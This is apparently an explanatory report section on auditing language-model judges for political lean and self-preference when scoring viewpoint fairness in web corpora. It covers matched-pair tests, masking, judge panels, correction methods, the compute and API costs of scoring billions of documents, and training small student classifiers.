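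A judge shows self-preference when it gives extra credit to text that it or a related model wrote. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) lists this among the documented biases of language-model judges, and it matters here because models now write some web pages. A high score for the judge's own text doesn't prove self-preference, since the judge may be lenient with everyone or the text may be good. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) therefore uses pairs in which judge and writer come from different model families to estimate how generous each judge is and how well each model writes. It uses those estimates to predict the score a judge would give its own family's text, and counts only the excess over that prediction as self-preference.

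The test has to use the fairness rubric itself. Asking the judge for its own political opinions would be quicker, but the answers may not carry over to another task. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) gave 66 models a Swiss questionnaire on 75 policy questions, and their answers most closely matched those of left-wing politicians. However, when nine leading models voted on 48 real Swiss referenda, their votes were centrist overall and inconsistent across languages. Two of the nine voted no on 83% to 94% of proposals, at similar rates for progressive and conservative ones, which resembles general severity more than a political lean.

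### Four judges and two encyclopaedias

Grokipedia is an online encyclopaedia that xAI launched in October 2025 as a more neutral alternative to Wikipedia. xAI's model, Grok, writes the articles. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) used four language models to compare how the two encyclopaedias describe politicians.

The audit started with a list of people who had served in government between 2016 and 2023. It used expert ratings from the V-Party dataset to score each politician's party on nine dimensions, including economic policy, immigration and LGBT equality, so no language model helped define the ideologies being compared. Removing politicians without an article in both encyclopaedias, articles under 300 words and a few doubtful matches left 1,394 pairs of articles on politicians from 145 countries.

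Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Mistral Medium 3.5 each rated every article once. The prompt defined neutrality much as Wikipedia's rule does, including separating facts from opinions and avoiding judgemental language. Each model gave a short explanation and chose one of five labels, from "strongly biased against" the politician (−2) to "strongly biased in favor" (+2), with 0 for a neutral article. The scale therefore measures how an article treats a person, which is closer to neutral wording than to engagement with counterarguments.

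In the table, "average bias" is the mean size of the ratings regardless of direction, so it runs from 0 to 2.

| Judge | Wikipedia: rated neutral | Grokipedia: rated neutral | Wikipedia: average bias | Grokipedia: average bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 89.7% | 84.2% | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Mistral | 86.7% | 79.2% | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Grok | 70.0% | 65.6% | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Claude | 34.7% | 15.2% | 0.71 | 0.95 |

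The judges differed widely in severity. Across both encyclopaedias, DeepSeek rated 86.9% of articles neutral, while Claude rated 25% neutral. All four judges gave the same rating to only 23.96% of articles, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.403.

The four judges differed so much in severity that they could all give the same rating to at most about 38% of articles, however similarly they ranked them. Claude rated 25% of articles neutral, so all four could agree on "neutral" for at most 25%. DeepSeek rated about 13% biased, so all four could agree on a biased label for at most another 13%. Their ratings were within one point of each other 88% of the time.

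Despite these differences, all four judges, including Grok, rated Grokipedia less neutral than Wikipedia. The encyclopaedias also seemed to favour different politicians. In Grokipedia, favourability ratings rose by 0.22 points for each standard deviation further right a politician's party was on economic policy, while in Wikipedia they hardly changed. For each standard deviation of support for LGBT equality, favourability ratings rose by 0.08 points in Wikipedia and fell by 0.10 points in Grokipedia.

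### What the shared direction supports

Each judge rated both encyclopaedias, so how severe a judge is has little effect on the comparison. Claude was strict with both and still rated Grokipedia as more biased. The result also doesn't depend on a lean peculiar to one judge, since four models from four developers all rated Grokipedia as more biased.

Self-preference didn't reverse the result either. Grok's average bias rating was 0.04 points higher for Grokipedia than for Wikipedia, compared with an average difference of 0.14 points for the other three judges. Grok's ratings may slightly favour its own text, or they may vary less between articles of any kind.

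Vlahos and colleagues argue that because Grok rated its own output as biased, the ideological patterns must come from the articles, not the judges. The evidence doesn't establish this, because all four judges could share a political lean. The researchers themselves note that earlier studies have found most leading models to be left of centre.

Their design rules out a simple version of this problem. If the judges scored every article about a right-wing politician as too favourable, they would do so for both encyclopaedias, and comparing two articles about the same person would cancel the error. A political lean that depended on the wording wouldn't cancel. Suppose all four judges labelled praise for a tax cut as loaded language and praise for an equality law as plain description. They would then find more bias in an encyclopaedia that had more praise for tax cuts, even if the two were equally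 neutral.

The judges could also share a preference for Wikipedia's style, which they have probably seen in training. Vlahos and colleagues reran 100 pairs without the definition of neutrality in the prompt, and 86.25% of the ratings stayed the same. This suggests that the definition didn't determine the result, but removing it wouldn't remove a preference the models had already learned. Vlahos and colleagues acknowledge that the audit has no human ratings to settle whether the judges have this preference.

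A small calibration test suggests that several judges may shift scores in the same direction. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) used Grok-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges because in early trials they had seemed to be on the right, on the left and near the centre, respectively. The judges scored a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a balanced text on a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left). On average, the left-leaning text scored +50.1, the right-leaning one −62.3 and the balanced one +15.5. The judges agreed most closely on the balanced text, which they all placed left of zero, with a standard deviation of 1.59, compared with 7.76 and 10.57 for the other two.

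This is weak evidence because it comes from only one text of each kind. The scoring method may also have caused the shift. The score combines ten traits, and one of them, "nuanced pragmatism", appears to count towards the left, which would move a balanced text's score to the left. Averaging three judges from across the political spectrum did not remove the shift.

### How beliefs can change quality scores

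A judge may score one side higher just because that side's conclusions match what the judge learned in training, even if the judge has nothing like a political loyalty. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models rate how persuasive arguments were from 1 to 7. One model gave the bare sentence "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" a 6 and the opposite claim a 1. Human raters gave both a 1 because neither offers any evidence.

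One of the sentences is true, which could explain the model's ratings. To rule out that explanation, the researchers trained a small open model, OLMo-3 7B, on 1,002 documents praising an invented person, Soriel Anvik. Its rating of "Soriel Anvik is honest" rose from 1 to 6, and its rating of a strong argument against Anvik fell from 7 to 1. In a separate run with 836 hostile documents, its rating of "Soriel Anvik is selfish" rose from 1 to 7. Nobody can be right or wrong about an invented person, so the training text must have caused the shifts.

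Those are the most extreme cases. The average shifts were between about 1.0 and 1.7 points, and the training went through the documents 40 times in one run and 500 times in the other. The experiment therefore shows that one-sided text can change a model's ratings of arguments, but it doesn't measure how much such text has changed the ratings of any commercial judge. The finding still matters for scoring a corpus, because the judge learned from web text much like the text it is scoring. If web pages praise one position more often, the judge may give higher scores to pages that defend it.

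The same problem appeared when models marked essays. Among well-written essays with the same structure, GPT-4o-mini scored those with harmful conclusions 2.76 points lower than the others, while Llama 3.1 8B scored them only 0.24 points lower. These essays and most of the striking examples concern misinformation or offensive stereotypes, so ordinary political disputes may produce smaller gaps.

Zahraei and colleagues report that models confused belief with quality even when the prompt told them to judge rhetoric alone, and that asking for explicit reasoning made the bias worse in 40% of conditions. Reasoning first can improve agreement with people, as Soumik found, but because it can also worsen the bias, a team should repeat the lean test after adding a reasoning step.

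### Matched texts with the sides exchanged

The main test for political lean uses pairs of texts that argue for opposite conclusions in the same way. A partner for the earlier rent-control post would oppose rent control, give six reasons, answer the main objection, misstate another and ignore two. The judge should give both texts a 3.

The set needs pairs at every grade from 1 to 5. If every text deserved a 1, a strict judge could not mark one side down any further. Several writers or models should draft the pairs, so that self-preference doesn't distort the result. People from both sides should then edit each pair until they accept its two texts as equally fair. The judge scores each text in a separate call, with the order of the sides in the prompt controlled as before.

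For pair i, let d_i be the score of the version that favours the left minus the score of the version that favours the right. Then, for n pairs:

lean = (d_1 + d_2 + … + d_n) / n

A positive lean means that the judge is more generous to left-leaning texts. A 95% confidence interval shows how uncertain the estimate is, where s is the standard deviation of the differences:

lean ± 1.98 × s / √n

The multiplier 1.98 is for about 100 pairs. Suppose a judge scores 100 pairs as follows:

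| Left version's score minus right version's | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| +2 | 4 |
| +1 | 30 |
| 0 | 52 |
| −1 | 12 |
| −2 | 2 |

The differences add up to 8 + 30 − 12 − 4 = 22, so the lean is 0.22 points. Their standard deviation is 0.79, which gives a margin of 1.98 × 0.79 / 10, or about 0.16. The interval runs from 0.06 to 0.38, which excludes zero, so the judge probably favours the left on texts like these.

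This calculation treats the pairs as independent. If they cover only ten topics with ten pairs each, any bias the judge has on one topic will affect ten differences at once. With a correlation of 0.2 between differences on the same topic, the variance of the average grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The interval then runs from about −0.04 to 0.48, which includes zero. It is therefore better to spread the pairs over many topics, with only a few on each.

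The team should still report lean by topic, though those estimates will be rough. A judge that favours the left by 0.4 points on abortion and the right by 0.4 on taxation has an average lean of zero if both topics have the same number of pairs. The objection marks can help the team find the cause of a lean. If the judge marks right-leaning authors' accounts of objections as "misstated" more often than left-leaning authors' in pairs that should match, the team can read those quotations and check whether the error lies in the judge's marking or in the pair itself.

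### When one side has better evidence

One objection to matched texts is that the two sides of a question may not have equally good evidence. Suppose one text argues that schools should require a vaccine and answers fears of side effects with safety data. Its partner argues against the requirement and answers concerns about outbreaks by claiming that the vaccine causes autism. The texts have the same structure, but a lower score for the second might reflect its weaker evidence rather than political bias in the judge.

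The strength of this objection depends on the rubric. The rent-control rubric scores whether the author gives a reason against an objection, not whether the reason is correct, so both texts should get the same score. A judge that marks the second text down isn't following the rubric, even if its assessment of vaccines is right. But under a rubric that measures proportion, the evidence matters, so the two texts should get different scores.

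Restricting the test to value questions, such as how to weigh privacy against security, avoids most of the difficulty, but it leaves the judge untested on factual disputes, where its beliefs may matter most. To test those, a team can invent the facts. For example, both texts could discuss a bus scheme in a made-up town and cite the same made-up traffic survey, so that the judge has no outside knowledge of the scheme. Invented names can also affect the results. In one study of international conflicts, the judge rated answers as favouring one invented country, Aurelia, over another, Ferrum, in 76% of the pairs with a clear direction. Giving each name to both sides equally often would remove that effect.

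A team can also ask people whether the texts are really equal. If raters from both sides score every pair blind, the lean relative to people is

adjusted lean = mean of (d_judge − d_people)

If people also score the left-leaning versions 0.15 points higher on average, only 0.07 of the judge's 0.22-point gap remains unexplained. This correction is less reliable when the raters are not politically balanced.

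### Names masked

Matched texts take time to write, but a team can also edit real documents. The simplest edit is to replace the names of parties and politicians, which often influence a model's labels. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) tested the influence of party names with 200 statements on immigration from Austrian party manifestos. They inserted different party names into the same sentences and had four models label each version as positive, neutral or negative about immigration.

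By the more cautious estimate, adding the Green Party's name made a positive label 13.9 percentage points more likely, and adding the far-right Freedom Party's name made it 15.9 points less likely. In an earlier experiment with the same statements, only those two parties' names affected human coders' labels, but the names of the centre-left and centre-right parties also affected the models' labels. The models are from the GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3 generation, which is now old.

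It is sometimes reasonable for the judge to use the party name. "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" is vague, and knowing which party wrote it helps a reader guess what it means. This doesn't apply to counterargument engagement, because whether an author answered an objection doesn't depend on the author's party.

*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026), the study with the invented countries, also has the most careful masking test. The researchers had seven models analyse each hypothetical conflict twice, with the attacking and attacked countries exchanged. A judge, Claude Opus 4.5, then scored how unequally each pair of answers treated the two countries, from 0 to 15. To test whether the judge was itself biased for or against particular countries, the researchers hid the countries' identities in 1,050 pairs.

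When the researchers replaced only the countries' names, a second model, GLM-4.7, could still identify both countries in about 45% of pairs involving an active conflict. That fell to 10% when they also replaced capitals, leaders and characteristic places.

Masking the countries lowered Claude's scores by 0.25 points for those in conflict or tension and by 0.05 for fictional ones, so knowing the countries accounted for about 0.2 points out of 15. The direction of the judgments changed much more. Among the pairs with a clear direction, the share in which the answers seemed to favour Israel fell from 78% to 50%, and the share for the United States fell from 79% to 54%. The share for Ukraine fell less, from 82% to 72%. Abboud and colleagues point out that masking may remove either the judge's prejudice or knowledge that it was using properly, and that they can't tell which from their design.

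A masking test for fairness scores should report the change for each political side, because opposite changes can cancel out in an average over all pages. A team would score perhaps 400 contested pages with and without names, then compare the average change for pages that favour the left with that for pages that favour the right. Masking is less suitable for scoring the whole corpus. Finding every name, slogan and nickname in billions of documents is hard, and removing them may leave the judge unable to tell whether the author describes a real opponent's argument correctly.

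### Source removed

A text's stated source can affect the judge even if the text contains no political names. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, asked four models how much they agreed with 4,800 statements on 24 sensitive topics. Each model rated every statement under ten conditions, including with no source and with the statement attributed to "a person", to a person from France, China or the United States, or to various language models.

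When the statements had no source, average agreement was mostly above 90%, whichever model had written them. Attributing the same statements to a person from China lowered agreement in all four models. DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement fell by 6 percentage points overall and by 24 points on international politics. Its agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the statement was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle.

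These ratings measure agreement with a claim, so the effect may be larger or smaller for fairness, but the same kind of reasoning could easily affect a fairness score. A judge that associates a conservative newspaper with one-sidedness might classify a brief concession there as insincere, but accept the same concession from a paper it rates as more trustworthy.

To test whether a publisher's identity affects the score, a team can score the same page in three versions: with its real web address and publisher, with neither, and with those of a publisher from the other political side. The team should also check the page text for the publisher's name, which often appears in lines like "subscribe to our newsletter". For the real scoring run, it can leave the address and publisher out of the prompt at no extra cost. *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, the University of Zurich's summary of the study,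 recommends running the same questions with and without a source, or checking the results with a second model.

Reading the judge's explanations can't replace these tests. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that judges' explanations rarely mentioned cues added to the prompt, even when those cues sharply changed the verdicts.

### Comparing several judges

After testing one judge, a team can run the same matched pairs through others and compare lean and severity separately. This prevents the common mistake of rejecting a judge as biased because it is strict. In *Poli-Bias*, GLM-4.7 scored all seven models 1.5 to 2.2 points higher than Claude did, but the two judges ranked them almost identically. Blind human annotators scored between the two, so neither judge had the right severity.

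The next step is often to average the judges' scores. A simple model shows what this can achieve. Let judge j's lean be

lean_j = c + e_j

where c is the lean that all the judges share and e_j is the part peculiar to that judge. For a panel of k judges, the lean of the average score is

panel lean = c + (e_1 + e_2 + … + e_k) / k

If the individual parts are independent and average zero, their average tends to shrink as the panel grows. If each has a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the average of four has a standard deviation of 0.1. But adding judges does not change c. A panel of 20 models that all learned the same political assumptions from similar web text would give a very stable score with the same lean as its members.

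Averaging also dilutes self-preference. If one judge in four gives its own text an extra 0.4 points, the panel's score rises by only 0.1. Because judges differ in severity, it matters that the same ones score every document. If Claude scored one half of a corpus and DeepSeek the other, Claude's half would look far more biased, judging by the encyclopaedia audit.

Adding a right-leaning judge offsets left-leaning ones only if their leans are opposite and about equal on each topic. Barmettler's results also suggest that a model's questionnaire answers are a poor guide to which judges would offset each other. It is safer to choose judges by their measured leans on matched pairs and then check the panel on new pairs.

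A panel of judges can agree with people and still lean to one side. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared three judges with three human annotators on 100 texts rated from far left to far right, and the two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.626. This is a respectable result, because the researchers deliberately took the texts from the condition in which the judges agreed least. But as with Llama's ratings of the Supreme Court documents, a correlation can't reveal a constant shift, such as every judge placing every text too far left. The team therefore also has to compare the average scores for each side.

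A limited search found no study that measures how much of their political error the judges on a panel share. Until someone measures this, a unanimous panel is best treated as evidence that the result doesn't depend on the choice of judge, not that it is unbiased.

### Correcting for a lean

If every available judge has a lean, a team can subtract it from the results. Suppose an audit gives left-leaning pages an average fairness score of 3.1 and right-leaning pages 2.8. Subtracting the lean of 0.22 from the worked example reduces the gap from 0.3 points to 0.08. But the lean could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.38, so the corrected gap could be anywhere from −0.08 to 0.24, even ignoring other sources of error. The audit therefore doesn't show which side's pages are fairer.

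This correction assumes that the judge scores untidy web pages the same way it scores the matched texts. A team can check this by comparing the judge's scores on real pages with those of raters from both sides. The correction also works better for averages than for individual documents. In the worked example, the judge gave both versions the same score in 52 of 100 pairs, so subtracting 0.22 points from the score of every left-leaning page would make many correct scores wrong.

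If the scores will be used as a filter or as training labels, it is better to reduce the judge's lean before scoring. The easiest way is to leave out the source. The objection marks probably help too, since the judge has to support each one with a quotation, though nobody seems to have tested their effect on lean. A panel of judges is worth the extra cost if the matched pairs show that its members lean differently. Ratings from people on both sides are always needed, because no other check here can reveal a lean that all the judges share.

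## What it costs to score millions or billions of documents

Naming the sides in both orders doubles the number of scoring calls, and using a panel of four judges multiplies that by four, for eight times as many calls in total. This is manageable for a few hundred test documents, but on a whole corpus it may limit a team to scoring a sample of pages instead of every page.

### The cost formula

The cost of a scoring run is

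cost = N × J × K × (T_in × p_in + T_out × p_out)

N is the number of documents, J the number of judges and K the number of orderings. T_in is the number of tokens the judge reads per call (the prompt plus the document), and T_out is the number it writes. The two p's are prices per token. A team with its own hardware can use computing time per token instead. Output tokens usually cost more because they take longer to write than input tokens take to read.

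The instructions can be much longer than the document. To label their training data, Idahl and colleagues used a prompt of about 14,000 tokens that contained their whole rubric. With a 1,000-token document, the input is about 15,000 tokens, and 93% of them are the same every time. With the 800-token prompt they wrote for their own small models, the input is 1,800 tokens.

Prompt caching narrows this gap. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* explains that the first request stores the processed opening of a prompt, and later requests that begin with exactly the same text reuse it. OpenAI offers caching on the same principle. The rubric therefore has to come first and the document last, and a timestamp at the top would prevent any reuse. In the second call of the fairness prompt, the list of objections and the order of the sides also vary, so they belong after the rubric.

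On most of Anthropic's models, reused text costs a tenth of the normal input price. At that rate, the long prompt costs as much as 1,400 ordinary tokens and the short one as much as 80. Adding the 1,000-token document brings the totals to 2,400 and 1,080, so scoring a document with the long prompt costs 2.2 times as much as with the short one, down from 8.3 times at the normal price.

The minimum prompt length for caching varies by model. AWS's *Prompt caching for faster model inference* lists 512 tokens for Claude Haiku 5.5, so the 800-token prompt qualifies. The older Haiku 4.5 needs 4,096, and it processes shorter prompts at full price without an error message. Cached text expires after five minutes without use. Large batches can take longer than that, so Anthropic's *Batch processing* suggests paying a little more for a cache that lasts an hour.

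### What a million documents cost at current prices

In late 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Haiku 5.5, a model meant for high-volume work such as classification, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. Customers who can wait for results pay half that through batch processing. The table gives the batch cost of scoring one million 1,000-token documents, with one judge, one ordering and 150 tokens of output per document. It assumes every request after the first reuses the stored prompt, which is slightly optimistic because requests sent at the same moment may not be able to reuse it.

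| Prompt length | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| 14,000 tokens | $788 | $158 |
| 800 tokens | $128 | $92 |

The same set-ups cost between $92,000 and $788,000 for a billion documents. Very long documents need a separate budget, because Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much per token for prompts over 100,000 tokens.

A full fairness record would cost more than this, since the judge copies out passages and marks each objection. If it writes 800 tokens instead of 150, the output alone costs $200 per million documents, compared with $90 for reading the short prompt and the document at full price. Caching doesn't reduce the output cost.

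*Essential-Web v1.0* measured how much output length matters when a team runs its own models. It compared a prompted 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a half-billion-parameter one on AMD's MI300X, a GPU (the type of chip that runs most language models). A GPU-hour is one GPU running for an hour.

| Set-up | Documents per second per GPU | GPU-hours per million documents |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, full prompt, 791 tokens of output | 1.4 | 198 |
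| Small model, same prompt and output format | 5.1 | 55 |
| Small model, full prompt, 51 tokens of output | 50.9 | 5.5 |
| Small model, no prompt, 51 tokens of output | 70.3 | 4.0 |

Making the model 64 times smaller made it only 3.6 times faster, while shortening the output made it another ten times faster. Removing the prompt added a further 1.4-fold speedup, even with caching on throughout. The small model didn't need instructions because it had learned the task from the large model's labels.

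These savings are a problem for fairness scoring because the quotations let a program check the judge's work. It makes sense for the large judge to write full records for the training sample and the small one to write only the marks and the score. The team then can't use quotations to check the scores for most of the corpus.

### A small trained judge: propella-1

Idahl and colleagues' propella-1 is a family of three small judge models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. To make the training data, several large models labelled documents in 57 languages using a 14,000-token prompt. The small models then learned to give the same labels from an 800-token prompt. Training took a few hours per model on four Nvidia H100 GPUs. Each model labels all 18 properties in one answer, and the software that runs it allows only valid values, so no answer has to be regenerated because of a formatting error.

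The test used 3,000 documents, with labels from Google's Gemini-3-Pro as the reference. The overall score averages 17 of the properties, leaving out a one-sentence description. Eleven of the 17 have ordered values and are scored with weighted kappa. Five allow several labels at once and are scored by how much the two sets of labels overlap. The last is a yes-or-no label for personal data, scored with F1.

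The largest model scored 0.779 and the smallest 0.729. The largest came closer to Gemini-3-Pro than Gemini-3-Flash and much larger open models did, even though those models had the full rubric. When Idahl and colleagues gave some of them the short prompt, they did worse, so a team can't get this saving just by shortening an untrained judge's prompt.

The score of 0.779 measures agreement with Gemini-3-Pro, not the percentage of labels that were correct. No people labelled the test documents, and the small models could make the same errors as Gemini-3-Pro because they learned from similar models. Idahl and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they haven't tested whether selecting documents by these labels improves a model trained on them. None of the 18 properties is viewpoint fairness, so it is also unknown whether a 4-billion-parameter model can distinguish a document that answers an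 objection from one that misstates it.

The speed figures are more directly useful because they depend mainly on how much text the model reads and writes. On one H100, the largest model labels 27 documents per second, or a million in 10.3 GPU-hours. On the older A100, a million documents take 27.0 GPU-hours. The smallest model is about a seventh of the size but takes only about a third less time, at 7.0 H100-hours per million. The published token rates work out to about 1,050 tokens per document and about 145 per answer.

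Idahl and colleagues labelled about 500 million documents from FineWeb-2, a multilingual web corpus, in about 3.5 hours on 3,936 A100s. That is roughly 13,800 GPU-hours, or 27.6 per million documents, almost exactly the rate expected from the single-GPU test. In total, they have published the largest model's labels for just over three billion documents from seven collections.

### Prompting a mid-size model instead

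A team that doesn't want to train a judge can prompt an existing open model. Ceron and colleagues prompted two such models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters, to sort documents by political leaning. They report about 24 hours per 100,000 documents on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, or 240 GPU-hours per million. They note that this figure is rough because the time depends on document length.

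This is 23 times propella-1's figure on an H100 but only 9 times its figure on an A100, and both chips come in 80-gigabyte versions. Ceron and colleagues also asked for only a single digit per document, while propella-1 fills in 18 properties, so their set-up could probably have run faster. Essential AI's large model needed only 198 GPU-hours per million documents while writing nearly 800 tokens for each one, though on a different chip.

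If each rate stays the same at a larger scale, a billion documents would take:

| Judge | Hardware | GPU-hours | Time on 500 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Essential-Web v1.0*, small trained model | MI300X | 3,800 | 8 hours |
| Idahl and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | H100 | 10,300 | 21 hours |
| The same model | A100 | 27,000 | 2 days |
| *Essential-Web v1.0*, large prompted model | MI300X | 198,000 | 17 days |
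| Ceron and colleagues, prompted models | 80 GB GPU | 240,000 | 20 days |

The first row comes from a real run over 23.6 billion documents, which took about 90,000 GPU-hours. At Ceron and colleagues' rate, processing that corpus would take 500 GPUs more than 15 months.

Projects do sometimes prompt a model at this scale. *CodeGraph* (2026) describes labelling hundreds of millions of source-code files with a prompted 30-billion-parameter model, which took about 400,000 A100-hours, or 65 days on 256 GPUs. That is between 400 and 2,000 GPU-hours per million files, depending on the exact number of files. The model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so a model with few active parameters can still need a lot of compute.

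Using a hosted model may be a cheaper way to avoid training than renting hardware. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, processing a million documents would cost $480 at Ceron and colleagues' speed and about $21 at propella-1's speed on an H100. Haiku 5.5 with the cached 14,000-token rubric costs $158, at least for short answers.

### What each option gives up

Scoring a random sample takes the least computing power. Ceron and colleagues did this because they lacked the computing power to classify whole corpora. They used reservoir sampling, which gives every document an equal chance of selection in one pass, without storing the corpus. The program keeps the first n documents, then each later document, the i-th, replaces a random document in the sample with probability n/i. At their processing rate, one GPU would take about two weeks to score the 1.4 million documents they analysed.

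The size of the sample determines how precise the result is, and the size of the corpus hardly matters. Suppose 5% of documents are contested, close to the 5.4% that Ceron and colleagues found to lean left or right. A sample of 200,000 then contains about 10,000 contested documents. If 60% of them are one-sided, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10,000) ≈ 0.01

or one percentage point, whether the corpus holds ten million documents or ten billion. But a sample can't tell a developer which other pages to delete. It also contains very little on rare questions: if one document in 100,000 discusses rent control, the sample has about two.

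The next table compares the options for a billion documents. It assumes that a large judge uses 240 GPU-hours per million calls. The judge first checks whether each document is contested, then scores the contested ones in both orders.

| Option | GPU-hours | What the team gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Large judge on a sample of 200,000 | 53 | Labels for the rest of the corpus, and detail on rare questions |
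| Classifier on everything | 1,500 | Quotations and marks that a person could check |
| Small trained judge on everything | 10,300 | Some agreement with the large judge, by an unknown amount for fairness |
| Cheap check, then large judge | 43,000 | Contested documents that the check misses |
| Large judge on everything | 264,000 | Nothing except money and time |

The figure for the classifier comes from a speed test in *Essential-Web v1.0*, in which the small model output a label directly instead of writing text. A classifier that works from stored embeddings can be faster still, but Varshney and colleagues' version uses only the first 512 tokens of each document, so it may miss objections that the author raises later. The figures for the classifier and the small judge exclude the cost of producing their training labels.

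A team that wants labels for every document must either train a small model to score them or use a low-compute check to reduce how much text a large model processes.

### Working through the two-step option

Suppose 50 million of a billion documents are contested. A small trained judge runs the contestedness check on everything. It finds 85% of the contested documents and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

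| | Contested | Not contested | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 42.5 million | 9.5 million | 52 million |
| Not flagged | 7.5 million | 940.5 million | 948 million |

The large judge repeats the check on the 52 million flagged documents and, if it makes no mistakes, discards the 9.5 million false alarms. It then scores the remaining 42.5 million in both orders:

| Stage | Calls | GPU-hours |
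|---|---|---|
| Small judge checks everything | 1 billion | 10,300 |
| Large judge repeats the check | 52 million | 12,480 |
| Large judge scores in both orders | 85 million | 20,400 |
| Total | | 43,180 |

This costs about a sixth as much as using the large judge throughout, because it avoids running that judge on 948 million recipes, manuals and similar pages.

The saving is smaller at API prices, which make long fairness records expensive. Suppose Haiku 5.5 runs the check and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which costs 20 times as much per token, does the scoring. If a check uses 1,800 input tokens and a scoring call uses 3,000 input tokens and 800 output tokens, the total at Anthropic's batch prices is about $780,000 without caching, ignoring the check's few output tokens. Using Sonnet for everything would cost about $2.5 million.

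The 7.5 million contested documents that the check misses never reach the large judge, while false alarms only cost money, so the check should flag too many documents rather than too few. Ceron and colleagues put recall (the share of relevant documents found) ahead of precision because a later step could remove false alarms. If a looser check finds 95% of the contested documents but wrongly flags 5% of the others, the large judge receives 95 million documents. Total computing time rises by 29%, to 55,900 GPU-hours, and the number of missed documents falls to 2.5 million.

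Missed documents can also distort an audit, because they are unlikely to be typical. A check might catch every diatribe but miss calm pages that concede a lot. Suppose 60% of all 50 million contested documents are one-sided, but only 30% of the 7.5 million missed ones are. Then 30 million documents are one-sided in total and the check misses 2.25 million of them. That leaves 27.75 million among the 42.5 million it finds, so the audit's estimate is about 65% instead of 60%.

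As in the comparison with human raters, a sample of the rejected documents can correct this. Running the large judge on a random 100,000 of the 948 million would take only about 25 GPU-hours and should find about 790 contested documents, enough to estimate how one-sided the missed documents are. The correction works for corpus averages, but most of the missed documents still have no label, so a fairness filter can't act on them.

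The check might also miss more documents from one political side than the other. In a test on 81 left-leaning and 64 right-leaning documents from a pretraining corpus, Ceron and colleagues' classifier found 81% of the left-leaning ones and 89% of the right-leaning ones, a gap that could be due to chance. On about 1,800 left- or right-leaning news articles, it found 59% and 75%, a gap too large to be chance. If a corpus had equal numbers of contested pages from each side, a check with the news-article rates would pass on a set that was 56% right-leaning and 44% left-leaning. Their classifier had to name the side, and a check that only has to detect whether a question is disputed may treat the two sides more equally. Running the check on the matched pairs used to test the judge for political lean, along with some uncontested pages, would show whether it does.

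## Training a cheap classifier on the judge's scores

A student model is trained only on documents and the large judge's scores, without the rubric, so it learns whatever features of the text predict those scores. If authors who answer objections also tend to write long pages, the student may learn to give longer pages higher scores. It would then match the judge well on most pages but score long diatribes too high. Choosing the training documents and testing the student therefore require as much care as the training itself.

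### Choosing the documents

Earlier projects give a rough idea of how many labels a student needs. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) introduced WebOrganizer, which sorts web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials and personal blogs. Each of its two students trained on a million labels from a small teacher, then on 80,000 from a far larger one. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (Ali, Brack and colleagues, 2025) introduced JQL, whose students score educational value in 35 languages. Their performance levelled off at about 500,000 labels.

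A student model can learn to score fairness only from contested pages. If 5% of pages are contested, a team has to run the contestedness check on a million random pages to find 50,000 contested ones. The team should also keep some uncontested pages, including near misses such as product reviews, so that the student learns to tell contested pages from uncontested ones.

On a random sample of contested pages, the student may score well just by recognising the topic. Suppose half the pages are about rent control and half about abortion, and 70% of the rent-control pages answer an objection but only 20% of the abortion pages do. A student that predicts "yes" for every rent-control page and "no" for every abortion page is right 75% of the time. If the team samples the pages so that half of those on each topic answer an objection, the same predictions are right only 50% of the time.

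The sample also needs to be balanced across political sides. Horych, Mandl and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Promises and Pitfalls of LLM Annotations in Dataset Labeling*, where they trained a classifier to spot loaded wording in single news sentences, a much narrower quality than engagement with counterarguments. They took articles from outlets whose political leaning two rating companies agreed on, and split them into about 400,000 sentences. They used an existing classifier to estimate which sentences were biased, then drew 64,712 of them in equal numbers from five political categories, with half of each category apparently biased. After the teacher models had labelled these sentences, the researchers trimmed the set to 48,330 so that it had exactly as many biased sentences as unbiased ones.

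That last step relies on the teachers' own labels, so it can miss their errors. If the teachers wrongly flagged many right-leaning sentences, the trimmed set would still have as many flagged as unflagged sentences in every category, and the student would learn the errors. Only human ratings from each category can reveal them.

A team could balance the training pages by question, side and score. With 50 questions, two sides and three score bands (low, middle and high), there are 300 combinations, so 50,000 pages would give about 167 for each. Some combinations will be scarce, such as posts that argue for the less popular side of a question and treat the other side fairly. The team can give those pages more weight in training. Adding machine-written pages is riskier, because the classifier might learn to recognise their style.

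### Collecting the teacher's labels

Ali and colleagues chose their teacher models by comparing language models' ratings with human ratings. Fifteen annotators rated 511 documents for educational value, with three ratings per document. In a pilot, some annotators given only written guidelines had misunderstood the task, so everyone attended a training session before the main study. Twelve language models then rated the same documents, translated into 35 languages. Their average rank correlations with the human ratings ranged from 0.46 to 0.70.

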